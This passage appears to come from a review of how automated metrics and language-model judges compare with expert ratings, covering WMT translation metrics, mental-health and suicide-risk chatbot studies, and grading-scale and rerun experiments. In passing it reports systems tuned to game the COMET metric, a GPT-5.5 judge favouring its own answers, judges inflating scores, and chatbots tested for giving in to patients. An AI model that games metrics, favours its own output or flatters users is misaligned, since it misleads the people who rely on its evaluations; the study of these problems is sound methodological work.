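The price of a metric explains little of this pattern. In the rare-disease study, the DeepSeek judge had a correlation of 0.18 without a reference, lower than any similarity metric, even though it was prompted directly about accuracy. With the reference, its correlation rose to 0.51. A metric has to measure the property that the experts are rating, using the facts needed to check it. Checking each reply against the clinic's drug database would cost almost nothing and would catch the daily methotrexate reply, but it couldn't measure whether a reply was clear or kind.

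### Ranking systems when single scores are poor

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, cites work by Novikova and colleagues in 2017 confirming that metrics do better on whole systems than on single sentences. A metric's average score for a system is made up of three parts:

average score = true average quality + bias for that system + average random error

If the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of s, averaging over n answers reduces the standard deviation to s/√n but does not change the bias.

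Suppose chatbot A is truly half a point better than chatbot B, and a metric's scores for single replies scatter around each chatbot's average with a standard deviation of two points. If the metric scores one reply from each, A scores higher only 57% of the time. With 400 replies from each, A's average is almost always higher. But suppose the metric also adds 0.7 points to B's scores for its wordy style, so that B's expected average is 0.2 points higher than A's. A then scores higher 47% of the time with one reply from each but only 8% of the time with 400, so collecting more replies makes choosing the worse chatbot more likely.

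The largest tests of metrics at both levels come from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. In 2025, professional annotators marked errors in translations and, for most languages, also scored each translation from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues compared dozens of metrics with these scores (2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The figures below are averages over 14 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each.

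| Metric | Accuracy on systems | Accuracy on single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 (trained on human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that never sees the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

These figures are accuracies on pairs, not correlations. For systems, accuracy measures how well a metric matches the annotators on which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is, and guessing would score about 0.5. For passages, it measures how often the metric matches the annotators on which of two translations of the same text is better, or that they are tied. The control gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.193 should be close to the share of pairs that the annotators tied. Random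 guessing without ties would then score about 0.40.

BLEU is only moderately better than guessing on single passages but fairly good at ranking systems. The judges were the best at ranking systems but worse than BLEU on single passages, possibly because they gave many translations the same score. Ties lower a metric's accuracy on single passages but matter less after scores are averaged.

The results were surprising because Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, had urged researchers to replace BLEU with neural metrics, which they found better and more robust. On 2019 WMT data, *DiffScore* (2026) reports an average Kendall correlation with human ratings of single segments of 0.34 for BERTScore and 0.22 for BLEU. In 2025 the two metrics were almost level. Lavie and colleagues have no full explanation, but they mention that the 2025 texts were harder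 and longer than before and that the competition covered more languages.

Lavie and colleagues found one cause of COMET's poor ranking of systems. Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which gives those systems a bias that averaging can't remove. When the researchers left out systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, about the same as BLEU's, which stayed at about 0.77.

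*In the Blind* (2026) has a starker example from the same competition. Three trained metrics ranked 56% to 58% of pairs of individual translations in the same order as the annotators. When scores were averaged for each system, the Kendall correlations with the annotators' rankings were only 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, even though averaging should have improved agreement. If there are no ties, these correlations correspond to 65%, 59% and 56% of system pairs in the annotators' order. Averaging essentially did not improve xCOMET's agreement, so most of its error must have been bias rather than noise.

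Trained metrics can also disagree with other automated metrics in languages with little training data. For translations from English into Bhojpuri, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.01 between xCOMET's scores and those of a GPT-4.1 judge.

BLEU has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the quality of the references. Its system-level accuracy was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones, while that of the GPT-4.1 judge, which used no references, was only 0.03 lower. Because the two groups contain different languages, reference quality may not explain all of BLEU's drop.

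A significance test accounts only for noise, so it doesn't protect against bias. Lavie and colleagues found that if two systems differ by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the BLEU difference is statistically significant. But the systems have to differ by 3.0 BLEU points before there is an 80% chance that the annotators' scores also differ significantly.

The rare-disease study shows a similar problem on a small scale. Its published averages for six models give Kendall correlations with the physicians' ratings of 1.0 for the GPT-4o judge, a little over 0.5 for ROUGE-L and BERTScore, 0.4 for BLEU and 0.2 for METEOR. All four similarity metrics ranked Gemma 2 last, while the physicians ranked it fourth and a DeepSeek model last. If the metrics scored Gemma 2 low because of its style, asking it more questions would not have changed its rank.

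Six models are too few to measure a ranking precisely, and some studies compare fewer. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports perfect system-level Kendall correlations for BLEU, METEOR and many other metrics in Indian languages, and cites them as evidence that the metrics are effective. The coefficients for each task are all 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, which suggests that the study compared only three systems, and a random ranking of three systems would match the experts' ranking one time in six.

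A metric can also rank systems well but miss dangerous answers. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, defined as those the annotator scored below 10. In Serbian, some systems wrote in the wrong alphabet. BLEU's F1 for detecting these failures was 18% at its best threshold, compared with 73% for the Claude 4 judge and 86% for a second human annotator.

For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) asked for metrics that mark each error and label it minor or major. The organisers convert the marks into a score by starting from 100 and subtracting 2.5 points for each minor error and 10 for each major one. If a translator turns "once a week" into "once a day" and a metric labels the error major, the translation loses 10 points however long the text is.

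## Studies comparing language-model judges with experts

Developers who give up on lightweight metrics usually turn to language-model judges. A judge can accept a paraphrase, follow an instruction such as "check the dose", and score several criteria separately, all for much less than a physician costs. In the rare-disease study, the GPT-4 judge followed the physicians' ratings much more closely than any similarity metric did. But results vary widely across studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 and correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 among those that reported them.

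In a typical comparison, experts and a judge score the same outputs with the same rubric, without knowing which system wrote each one. The judge may also receive a reference answer. The result can change a great deal depending on whose ratings the researchers treat as the standard. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. A good comparison also reports how well the experts agree with one another.

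### Four judges of mental-health answers

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, built the MentalAlign-70k dataset from 1,000 messages about mental-health problems. Each message had ten answers, one from the original counselling data and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four language-model judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which gave 70,000 expert ratings and 70,000 from each judge. The experts and judges used the same rubric. For example, a 5 for guidance requires specific steps or clear advice.

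Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of answers over all the conversations and calculated ICCs between these averages. Each judge did not score one model from its own company, which left nine sources. The first table gives the consistency coefficient, ICC(C,1), with its 95% interval.

| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
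| Guidance | 0.88 (0.76–0.98) | 0.85 (0.65–0.98) | 0.86 (0.56–0.96) | 0.95 (0.74–0.98) |
| Informativeness | 0.92 (0.83–0.97) | 0.86 (0.66–0.96) | 0.88 (0.52–0.96) | 0.92 (0.64–0.98) |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.73–0.99) | 0.80 (0.41–0.92) | 0.73 (0.27–0.83) | 0.87 (0.58–0.93) |
| Empathy | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) |
| Understanding | 0.79 (0.56–0.96) | 0.82 (0.55–0.88) | 0.36 (0.14–0.78) | 0.87 (0.64–0.94) |
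| Relevance | 0.73 (0.39–0.99) | 0.53 (0.27–0.83) | 0.31 (0.01–0.77) | 0.34 (0.07–0.67) |
| Safety | 0.69 (0.33–0.96) | 0.48 (0.12–0.86) | 0.38 (0.08–0.87) | 0.26 (0.08–0.70) |

The second table gives the agreement coefficient, ICC(A,1), for which the paper reports no intervals. The number in brackets is the judge's average score minus the experts'.

| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
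|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.84 (+0.25) | 0.48 (+0.77) | 0.68 (+0.49) | 0.79 (+0.44) |
| Informativeness | 0.92 (−0.10) | 0.68 (+0.46) | 0.88 (+0.12) | 0.91 (−0.14) |
| Helpfulness | 0.74 (+0.43) | 0.46 (+0.67) | 0.39 (+0.75) | 0.66 (+0.47) |
| Empathy | 0.47 (+0.64) | 0.29 (+0.82) | 0.38 (+0.70) | 0.50 (+0.58) |
| Understanding | 0.81 (+0.03) | 0.49 (+0.35) | 0.18 (+0.40) | 0.59 (+0.30) |
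| Relevance | 0.74 (+0.05) | 0.24 (+0.39) | 0.14 (+0.40) | 0.14 (+0.43) |
| Safety | 0.60 (+0.12) | 0.28 (+0.22) | 0.22 (+0.21) | 0.12 (+0.25) |

The judges gave higher scores than the experts in 26 of the 28 comparisons. Comparing the two tables separates this inflation from disagreement about which answers are better. GPT-4o ranked the sources for empathy much as the experts did (0.84), but its agreement with them was only 0.29 because it scored 0.82 points higher. Subtracting 0.82 from every score would raise agreement to about 0.85. For relevance, o4-mini scored 0.43 points higher than the experts, but correcting this would raise agreement only from 0.14 to about 0.37, because it also ranked the sources differently.

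Safety has some of the smallest inflation and the lowest consistency. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may require expertise that current models lack. A simpler explanation is that the nine models being rated differed much less in safety than in guidance. The experts' averages for these models ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety and from 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. In the paper's analysis of variance, the residual mean square was smaller for safety than for guidance for all four judges (0.016 against 0.056 for GPT-4o). If the rated models had differed as much in safety as in guidance, GPT-4o's safety residual would have given it a consistency of 0.95 instead of 0.48. Scores near the top of a scale also leave little room to disagree, and the test contained too few unsafe answers to show whether the judges are poor at recognising them.

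The high values for guidance depend heavily on one source, the original counselling replies. The published averages imply that the experts gave these replies only about 2.1 for guidance, well below the worst model. Leaving them out would reduce the variance of the experts' averages by about 60%. Part of the consistency therefore comes from agreeing that the original replies gave little guidance, which is easier than ranking the models. The original replies also scored lowest for empathy, which may explain the lopsided intervals there. Badawi and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing nine sources at random with replacement, and about a third of these draws omit the original replies.

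Averaging over 1,000 conversations also removes most of the noise in single ratings. For single answers, the paper's error statistics imply correlations with the experts of 0.53 to 0.61 for guidance, 0.47 to 0.50 for empathy, 0.36 to 0.52 for safety and 0.33 to 0.44 for relevance. These are the relevant figures for a clinic that wants to score individual replies.

The paper gives no measure of agreement among the three experts, so it is unclear how much better another expert would have done. The rating took 80 to 170 hours in total, at five to ten minutes per conversation, which is enough time for only one expert to read each conversation.

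### Suicide-risk conversations

Agreement was much closer in a study of VERA-MH, an open-source safety test. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Raters then used a 30-item form to assess five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The most serious problem they found determined whether the behaviour was "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm". A fourth category covered conversations without any sign of risk.

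Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, with three assigned to each. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). A GPT-4o judge using the same form had an alpha of 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) with the clinicians' majority rating, and three other judges had alphas from 0.77 to 0.82.

GPT-4o's agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating does not show that it was better than a single clinician, because a majority rating contains less noise than one person's rating. A fairer comparison adds GPT-4o to the three clinicians as a fourth rater, which gave an alpha of 0.76. Half of the pairs among these four raters are pairs of clinicians, so GPT-4o must have agreed with individual clinicians at about 0.75, nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It also did not inflate ratings overall, as it was harsher than the majority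 in 25 of 380 comparisons and more lenient in another 25.

The judges were less good at catching the worst behaviour. The majority rated 106 items as having high potential for harm. GPT-5.2 caught 90 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet nevertheless had the higher alpha, 0.82 against 0.78.

Spring Health, the company behind the test, employed the clinicians, trained them on the form and gave them feedback as they worked. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge can apply a detailed form much as trained clinicians do. It does not show whether clinicians elsewhere would agree with the form, or whether real conversations would be as easy to rate.

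### One judge, two scales

Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, also used GPT-4o as the judge for a system that rewrites clinical trial eligibility criteria. GPT-4o rated how closely each rewritten text matched the official revision, from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent). Ten experts scored 160 rewritten texts, which produced 200 pairs of ratings. The weighted kappa between judge and experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 among the experts themselves. Kappa fell to 0.29 on the yes-or-no question of whether the revision was acceptable.

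Ro and Abbasi-Asl explain that a yes-or-no answer discards partial agreement. A small difference in opinion can become a complete disagreement. Their weighted kappa squares the size of each disagreement, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts only a sixteenth as much as one between 0 and 4.

The judge may also have applied a stricter standard for "acceptable" than the experts did. In the main benchmark, it gave 75% of GPT-4o's texts a score of 3 or 4, where 3 means largely equivalent, but accepted only 20% of them. An expert who accepted "largely equivalent" texts would often have disagreed with it. Without the experts' own acceptance rate, this remains a guess. Either way, the 0.69 supports using the judge to compare systems, but the 0.29 is the relevant figure for approving individual revisions.

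Creative writing has no official text for judges to compare it with. In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, Kurry, Delichte and colleagues (2026) asked 60 students to write to a professor explaining why a paper was late, using pictures of hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the stories for originality, coherence and elaboration. On a random half of the stories, the consistency coefficient ICC(3,1) between the models' scores and the average of two human raters' scores was 0.50.

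The 95% interval ran from 0.18 to 0.73, which is compatible with anything from very weak to fairly good consistency. The coefficient also doesn't reflect score inflation. Kurry and colleagues describe the two raters as trained, not as experts, and don't report how well they agreed with each other. People can easily differ about how original a story is, so some of the disagreement may have come from the raters. The two models had an ICC of 0.67 with each other, but this could reflect shared preferences as easily as accuracy.

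### A correlation of 0.90 from five models

Some of the strongest results rest on very few data points. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, scored the interpretations. Four trained evaluators rated 60 of them, 12 from each model, with three evaluators rating each one.

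The judge's faithfulness scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings of coherence. The calculation is correct, but it uses only five pairs of averages, one pair for each model.

| Model | Human rating of coherence | Human rank | Judge's faithfulness score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.861 | 1 | 4.820 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 | 4.833 | 2 | 4.851 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.778 | 3 | 4.573 | 3 |
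| Command R+ | 4.167 | 4 | 4.251 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.056 | 5 | 3.728 | 5 |

With n items and a difference d between the two ranks of each, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × sum of d² / (n(n² − 1))

Only the top two models are out of order, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Each human average comes from 36 ratings, and Llama's ratings add up to only one point more than Qwen's. The correlation would have been 1 if the evaluators had given Llama's sentences two fewer points in total, and 0.70 if they had given Qwen's sentences three fewer. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.1 to 0.99.

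Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90 across five models, which matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for such small samples. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, five give a correlation of at least 0.90 and five give −0.90 or lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.08. They also calculated 20 correlations between human and automated scores, and selecting the highest makes a chance result more likely. The correlation between their overall human and judge scores was only 0.60.

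The judge's coherence scores are an even clearer reason for caution. Han and colleagues found that these scores had the strongest correlation with human ratings of overall quality, at 0.67, although the judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the same score. Four of the five models averaged between 4.994 and 5, so their ranking depended on differences of a few thousandths of a point.

The evaluators and the judge also valued different things in individual sentences. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. The evaluators gave the model's sentence 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated astonishment. In another case, a model turned a teacher's few hesitant words into a description of extensive experience, which the judge scored 5 and the evaluators 2.22.

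### Results with newer judges

Most of the judges above are at least a generation older than the models in use in December 2026, but newer judges have produced a similar range of results. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) compared judges' scores with expert scores on 100 answers about group social behaviour and reports correlations of 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators, whom the paper does not describe as experts, decided whether chatbot replies broke a specific rule. The kappa between annotators and judges was 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

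The weakest agreement comes from a study with some of the newest judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to choose the better of two answers to real clinical questions, on five criteria. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs. The average Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking of the four systems and the physicians' ranking was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining the judges into a jury gave −0.07. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every criterion.

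Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes a Kendall correlation by 0.33. On accuracy, the physicians' net preferences for Claude and Gemini differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so the order of those two systems is nearly arbitrary. The physicians also agreed weakly with one another (weighted kappas from 0.09 to 0.38). OpenEvidence ran the survey, in which its own product ranked first, and only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed it. The finding that GPT-5.5 favors its own output is more convincing than the exact correlations.

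Newer judges can also give higher scores than people while ranking systems in the same order. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two of the authors scored 73 claims written by three AI research systems. GPT-5 had an alpha of 0.68 with the first author, close to the second author's 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.11, though its Spearman correlation was 0.51 and it ranked the three systems in the same order. It scored the lowest-ranked system 0.92 points higher than the first author did and the highest-ranked system 1.71 points higher, so subtracting a constant would not fully correct its scores.

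Whether a judge counts as lenient can depend on which expert it is compared with. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 items that tested how chatbots handle uncertainty. All four judges approved more answers than the stricter clinician, and three approved more than the clinicians' consensus. The evidence that the judges were lenient was weaker when they were compared with the most lenient clinician.

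### What might explain the spread

Three of these studies used GPT-4o as a judge, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results differ.

| | Badawi and colleagues, safety only | Bentley and colleagues | Ro and Abbasi-Asl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | one rating from 1 to 5 | a form with 30 items | match with a target, from 0 to 4 |
| Human standard | probably one expert per answer | majority of three clinicians | individual experts |
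| Reference answer | no | no | yes |
| What they compared | averages for nine sources | single conversations | single texts |
| Result | ICC(C,1) 0.48, ICC(A,1) 0.28 | alpha 0.81 | weighted kappa 0.69 |

Language-model judges probably agree more closely with experts when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three model judges assessed 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. The panel's kappas with the two physicians were 0.96 and 0.94 on whether the chatbot gave in to the patient, but 0.87 and 0.77 on whether it had refused appropriately, which takes more judgment. The panel also approved more refusals than either physician. Because the two questions measure different things, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a more precise rubric. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from Williams and colleagues, whose best judge matched clinicians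 on only some of eleven criteria.

Measured agreement also depends on the human standard, since a majority or average is easier to match than a single expert. Discarding difficult cases can also make agreement look better. *POET* (2026) had two clinicians rate 200 suggested criteria for clinical trials, but compared the judge with them only on the 145 where they agreed. The judge gave the same score as the clinicians on 77% of these. It would probably have done worse on the other 55, where the clinicians disagreed.

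The effect of a reference answer is less predictable. Ro and Abbasi-Asl's judge was given a reference answer and agreed fairly well with experts, but Bentley and colleagues' judge did better without one. The rare-disease study tested the same judges with and without one, and found that it helped one judge greatly and another not at all.

The items may matter as much as any of these choices. Clinicians rated 24% of the behaviour in the VERA-MH conversations as potentially harmful, so the judge had many bad examples to detect. In MentalAlign-70k, nearly every source scored near the top of the safety scale. The two studies also differ in their rubrics, human standards, rater training and statistics, and any combination of these could account for the gap between 0.48 and 0.81. Separating their effects would require the same experts and judge to rate one set of answers several times, changing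 one feature of the procedure each time.

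## Experiments that change how the ratings are made

A controlled experiment keeps the items and raters the same and changes one feature of the procedure, such as the grading scale or the prompt. If agreement then changes by more than it would between two identical runs, that feature is the likely cause. Comparing separate studies can't isolate the cause, because their items, raters and procedures all differ.

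### The same items on three scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so only the range of numbers changed. The students used the scales in separate sessions about a week or more apart. The table gives ICC(A,1) between the students' average score and the models' average.

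| Task (benchmark) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Average error on 0–5, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.102 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.095 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.130 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.100 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.157 |
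| Open-ended chat (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.085 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.111 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement and the 0–10 scale the worst. Their tables have no confidence intervals, but a rough 95% interval for the pooled value of 0.853 is 0.80 to 0.89, which includes both of the other pooled values. This interval is somewhat too wide for comparing scales, because the same items appear on all three, so chance affects the three values in similar ways. But 150 items are almost certainly too few to establish the difference of 0.013 between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales, and may or may not be enough to establish the difference of 0.048 between 0–5 and 0–10.

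The poor result for the 0–10 scale may also be due to a few students. The reliability of the six men's average rating was 0.904 on the 0–5 scale, 0.836 on 0–10 and 0.898 on 0–100. For the six women, it was 0.933, 0.932 and 0.920. One or two men who rated erratically in one session could have produced this pattern.

As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures each (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). The 0–5 scale came first or joint first in six of the eight comparisons, but the 0–10 scale came last in only five. The eight comparisons are not independent tests because they all used the same items and student ratings. The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the study doesn't show that switching to it would improve a judge.

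The differences between tasks are much larger. On the 0–5 scale, the rough intervals are 0.79 to 0.96 for sentence similarity and 0.15 to 0.76 for chat. They are wide because each benchmark has only 25 items, but they don't overlap.

The clinic can draw only limited conclusions from the study because the raters were students, not experts, and because the models' average agreed with them better than any single model did. On the 0–5 scale, the average had an ICC of 0.853, while the single models' ICCs ranged from 0.596 for the small Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. A clinic that uses one model as its judge should expect an ICC in that range at best.

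### Small errors with a low ICC

The chat answers had the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale but also the smallest average error. This is possible because the chat answers varied much less than the sentence pairs did. If the errors are roughly normal, the published figures imply that true scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for sentence pairs and 0.4 points for chat answers. If the chat answers had varied as much as the sentence pairs, the same errors would have given an ICC of about 0.93.

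On chat answers, the models' average rating was typically within half a point of the students' average, but ratings typically differed from one answer to another by about half a point too.

To isolate the effect of the answers being rated, Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% on yes/no criteria and varied how much the answers differed in quality. As the answers went from nearly uniform to widely spread, KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes/no scores, rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu also calculated KR-20 for 180 test answers with known correct verdicts. It was 0.522 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which made some mistakes, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so it barely distinguished Haiku from a perfect judge.

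### Pooling unlike tasks

The pooled ICC of 0.853 is well above 0.72, the average of the six separate values, three of which are below 0.6. Pooling adds the differences between tasks to the variance between items, and a judge can get those differences right without being able to rank items within a task.

Suppose a physician scores four replies about depression 1, 2, 1 and 2, and four replies about colds 8, 9, 8 and 9. A judge gives the depression replies 1, 2, 2 and 1 and the cold replies 8, 9, 9 and 8. The judge's scores have no correlation with the physician's within either topic, but ICC(A,1) over all eight replies is 0.98. That value is appropriate if a clinic wants to know which topic its chatbot handles worse, but misleading if it wants to find the worst replies about depression.

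### Panels of different sizes

Li and colleagues also compared agreement among the students with agreement among the models. On summaries, the reliability was 0.930 for the twelve students and 0.573 for the six models. These values appear to be ICC(A,k), which rises with the number of raters, so part of the gap comes from the difference in panel size. The Spearman–Brown formula converts both to values for a single rater.

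| Task | Panel of 12 students | Panel of 6 models | One student | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The gap on summaries remains, at 0.53 against 0.18, so panel size doesn't explain it. The models may have ranked the summaries differently, or ranked them alike but differed in how harshly they scored them. A consistency coefficient would distinguish the two, but the published tables give only absolute agreement.

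On other tasks, the conversion changes how students and models compare. On truthfulness, the student panel looks more reliable than the model panel, but a single model is slightly more reliable than a single student. On toxicity and moral choices, the two panels look equal, but individual models agree with one another much more closely than individual students do. People hold different moral views, and models trained on similar text may share the same ones, so the models' closer agreement doesn't make them better judges of morality.

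### Running the same judge again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, it chose the better of two chat conversations or called a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs, followed by each judge's accuracy against human labels on the summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

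| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chat | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the chat comparisons. Taking the majority verdict improved accuracy on summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but most of the errors remained. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how consistent the verdicts were across runs.

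Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling, which makes the verdicts repeatable, reduces accuracy. The evidence is weak, because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Some newer LLM judges give nearly identical scores when they rate the same items again. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs, with an ICC(3,1) of 0.977. Agreement between the study's two judges was still limited, with an alpha of only 0.63.

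Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models each score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times to measure how much of the variation in scores reruns can remove. Differences between essays, including their topics, accounted for 60% of the variance. The models' overall severity contributed 17%, their reactions to particular essays and topics 15%, and variation between runs only 8%. These shares imply an ICC(A,1) of 0.60 between single scores from different models. Rerunning each model any number of times could raise it only to 0.65, while averaging one run from each of two models would give 0.75.

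Models can agree with each other without being accurate. The twelve models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

### Separating a new prompt from a second run

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for measuring the effect of a new prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions at temperature 0. Repeating the comparison with the same prompt changed the verdict (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of questions. The verdicts that changed were mostly close calls. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100.

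Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. Criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average for rerunning each of the two prompts unchanged. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning, which also removed some other instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This prompt was also far more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. The experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show which prompt gave better verdicts.

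In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as allowing decimals, shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of it. A detailed rubric made almost no difference to this sensitivity. The 20% includes any variation that a plain rerun would have caused, so it may overstate the effect of changing the scale.

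One of their results, on toxicity scales with negative numbers such as −5 to 5, is too systematic to be noise. The models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", although it was the middle of the scale, and they rated substantially more texts as highly toxic than on scales without negative numbers. For a quality that can be absent, such as the danger in a clinic's replies, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers whose lowest point means absence. The words on a scale can matter too. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) found that models' scores matched better between a five-point and a ten-point numerical scale than between two five-point scales, one of which used labels such as "Strongly Agree".

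The most useful experiment for the clinic used expert raters. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring*, Lin, Jin and Min (2026) had three experienced music teachers score 300 student essays about a Mozart piano sonata on a scale from 4 to 20. GPT-4o-mini then scored the same essays with three prompting methods. The offset is GPT-4o-mini's average score minus the teachers'. The column without the offset is calculated from the published errors.

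| Method | Pearson r | ICC(2,1) | Offset | ICC without the offset | ICC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.795 | 0.657 | −1.7 | 0.79 | 0.970 |
| Retrieved reference material | 0.669 | 0.525 | +1.9 | 0.67 | 0.928 |
| Five judgments combined | 0.545 | 0.537 | −0.1 | 0.54 | 0.990 |

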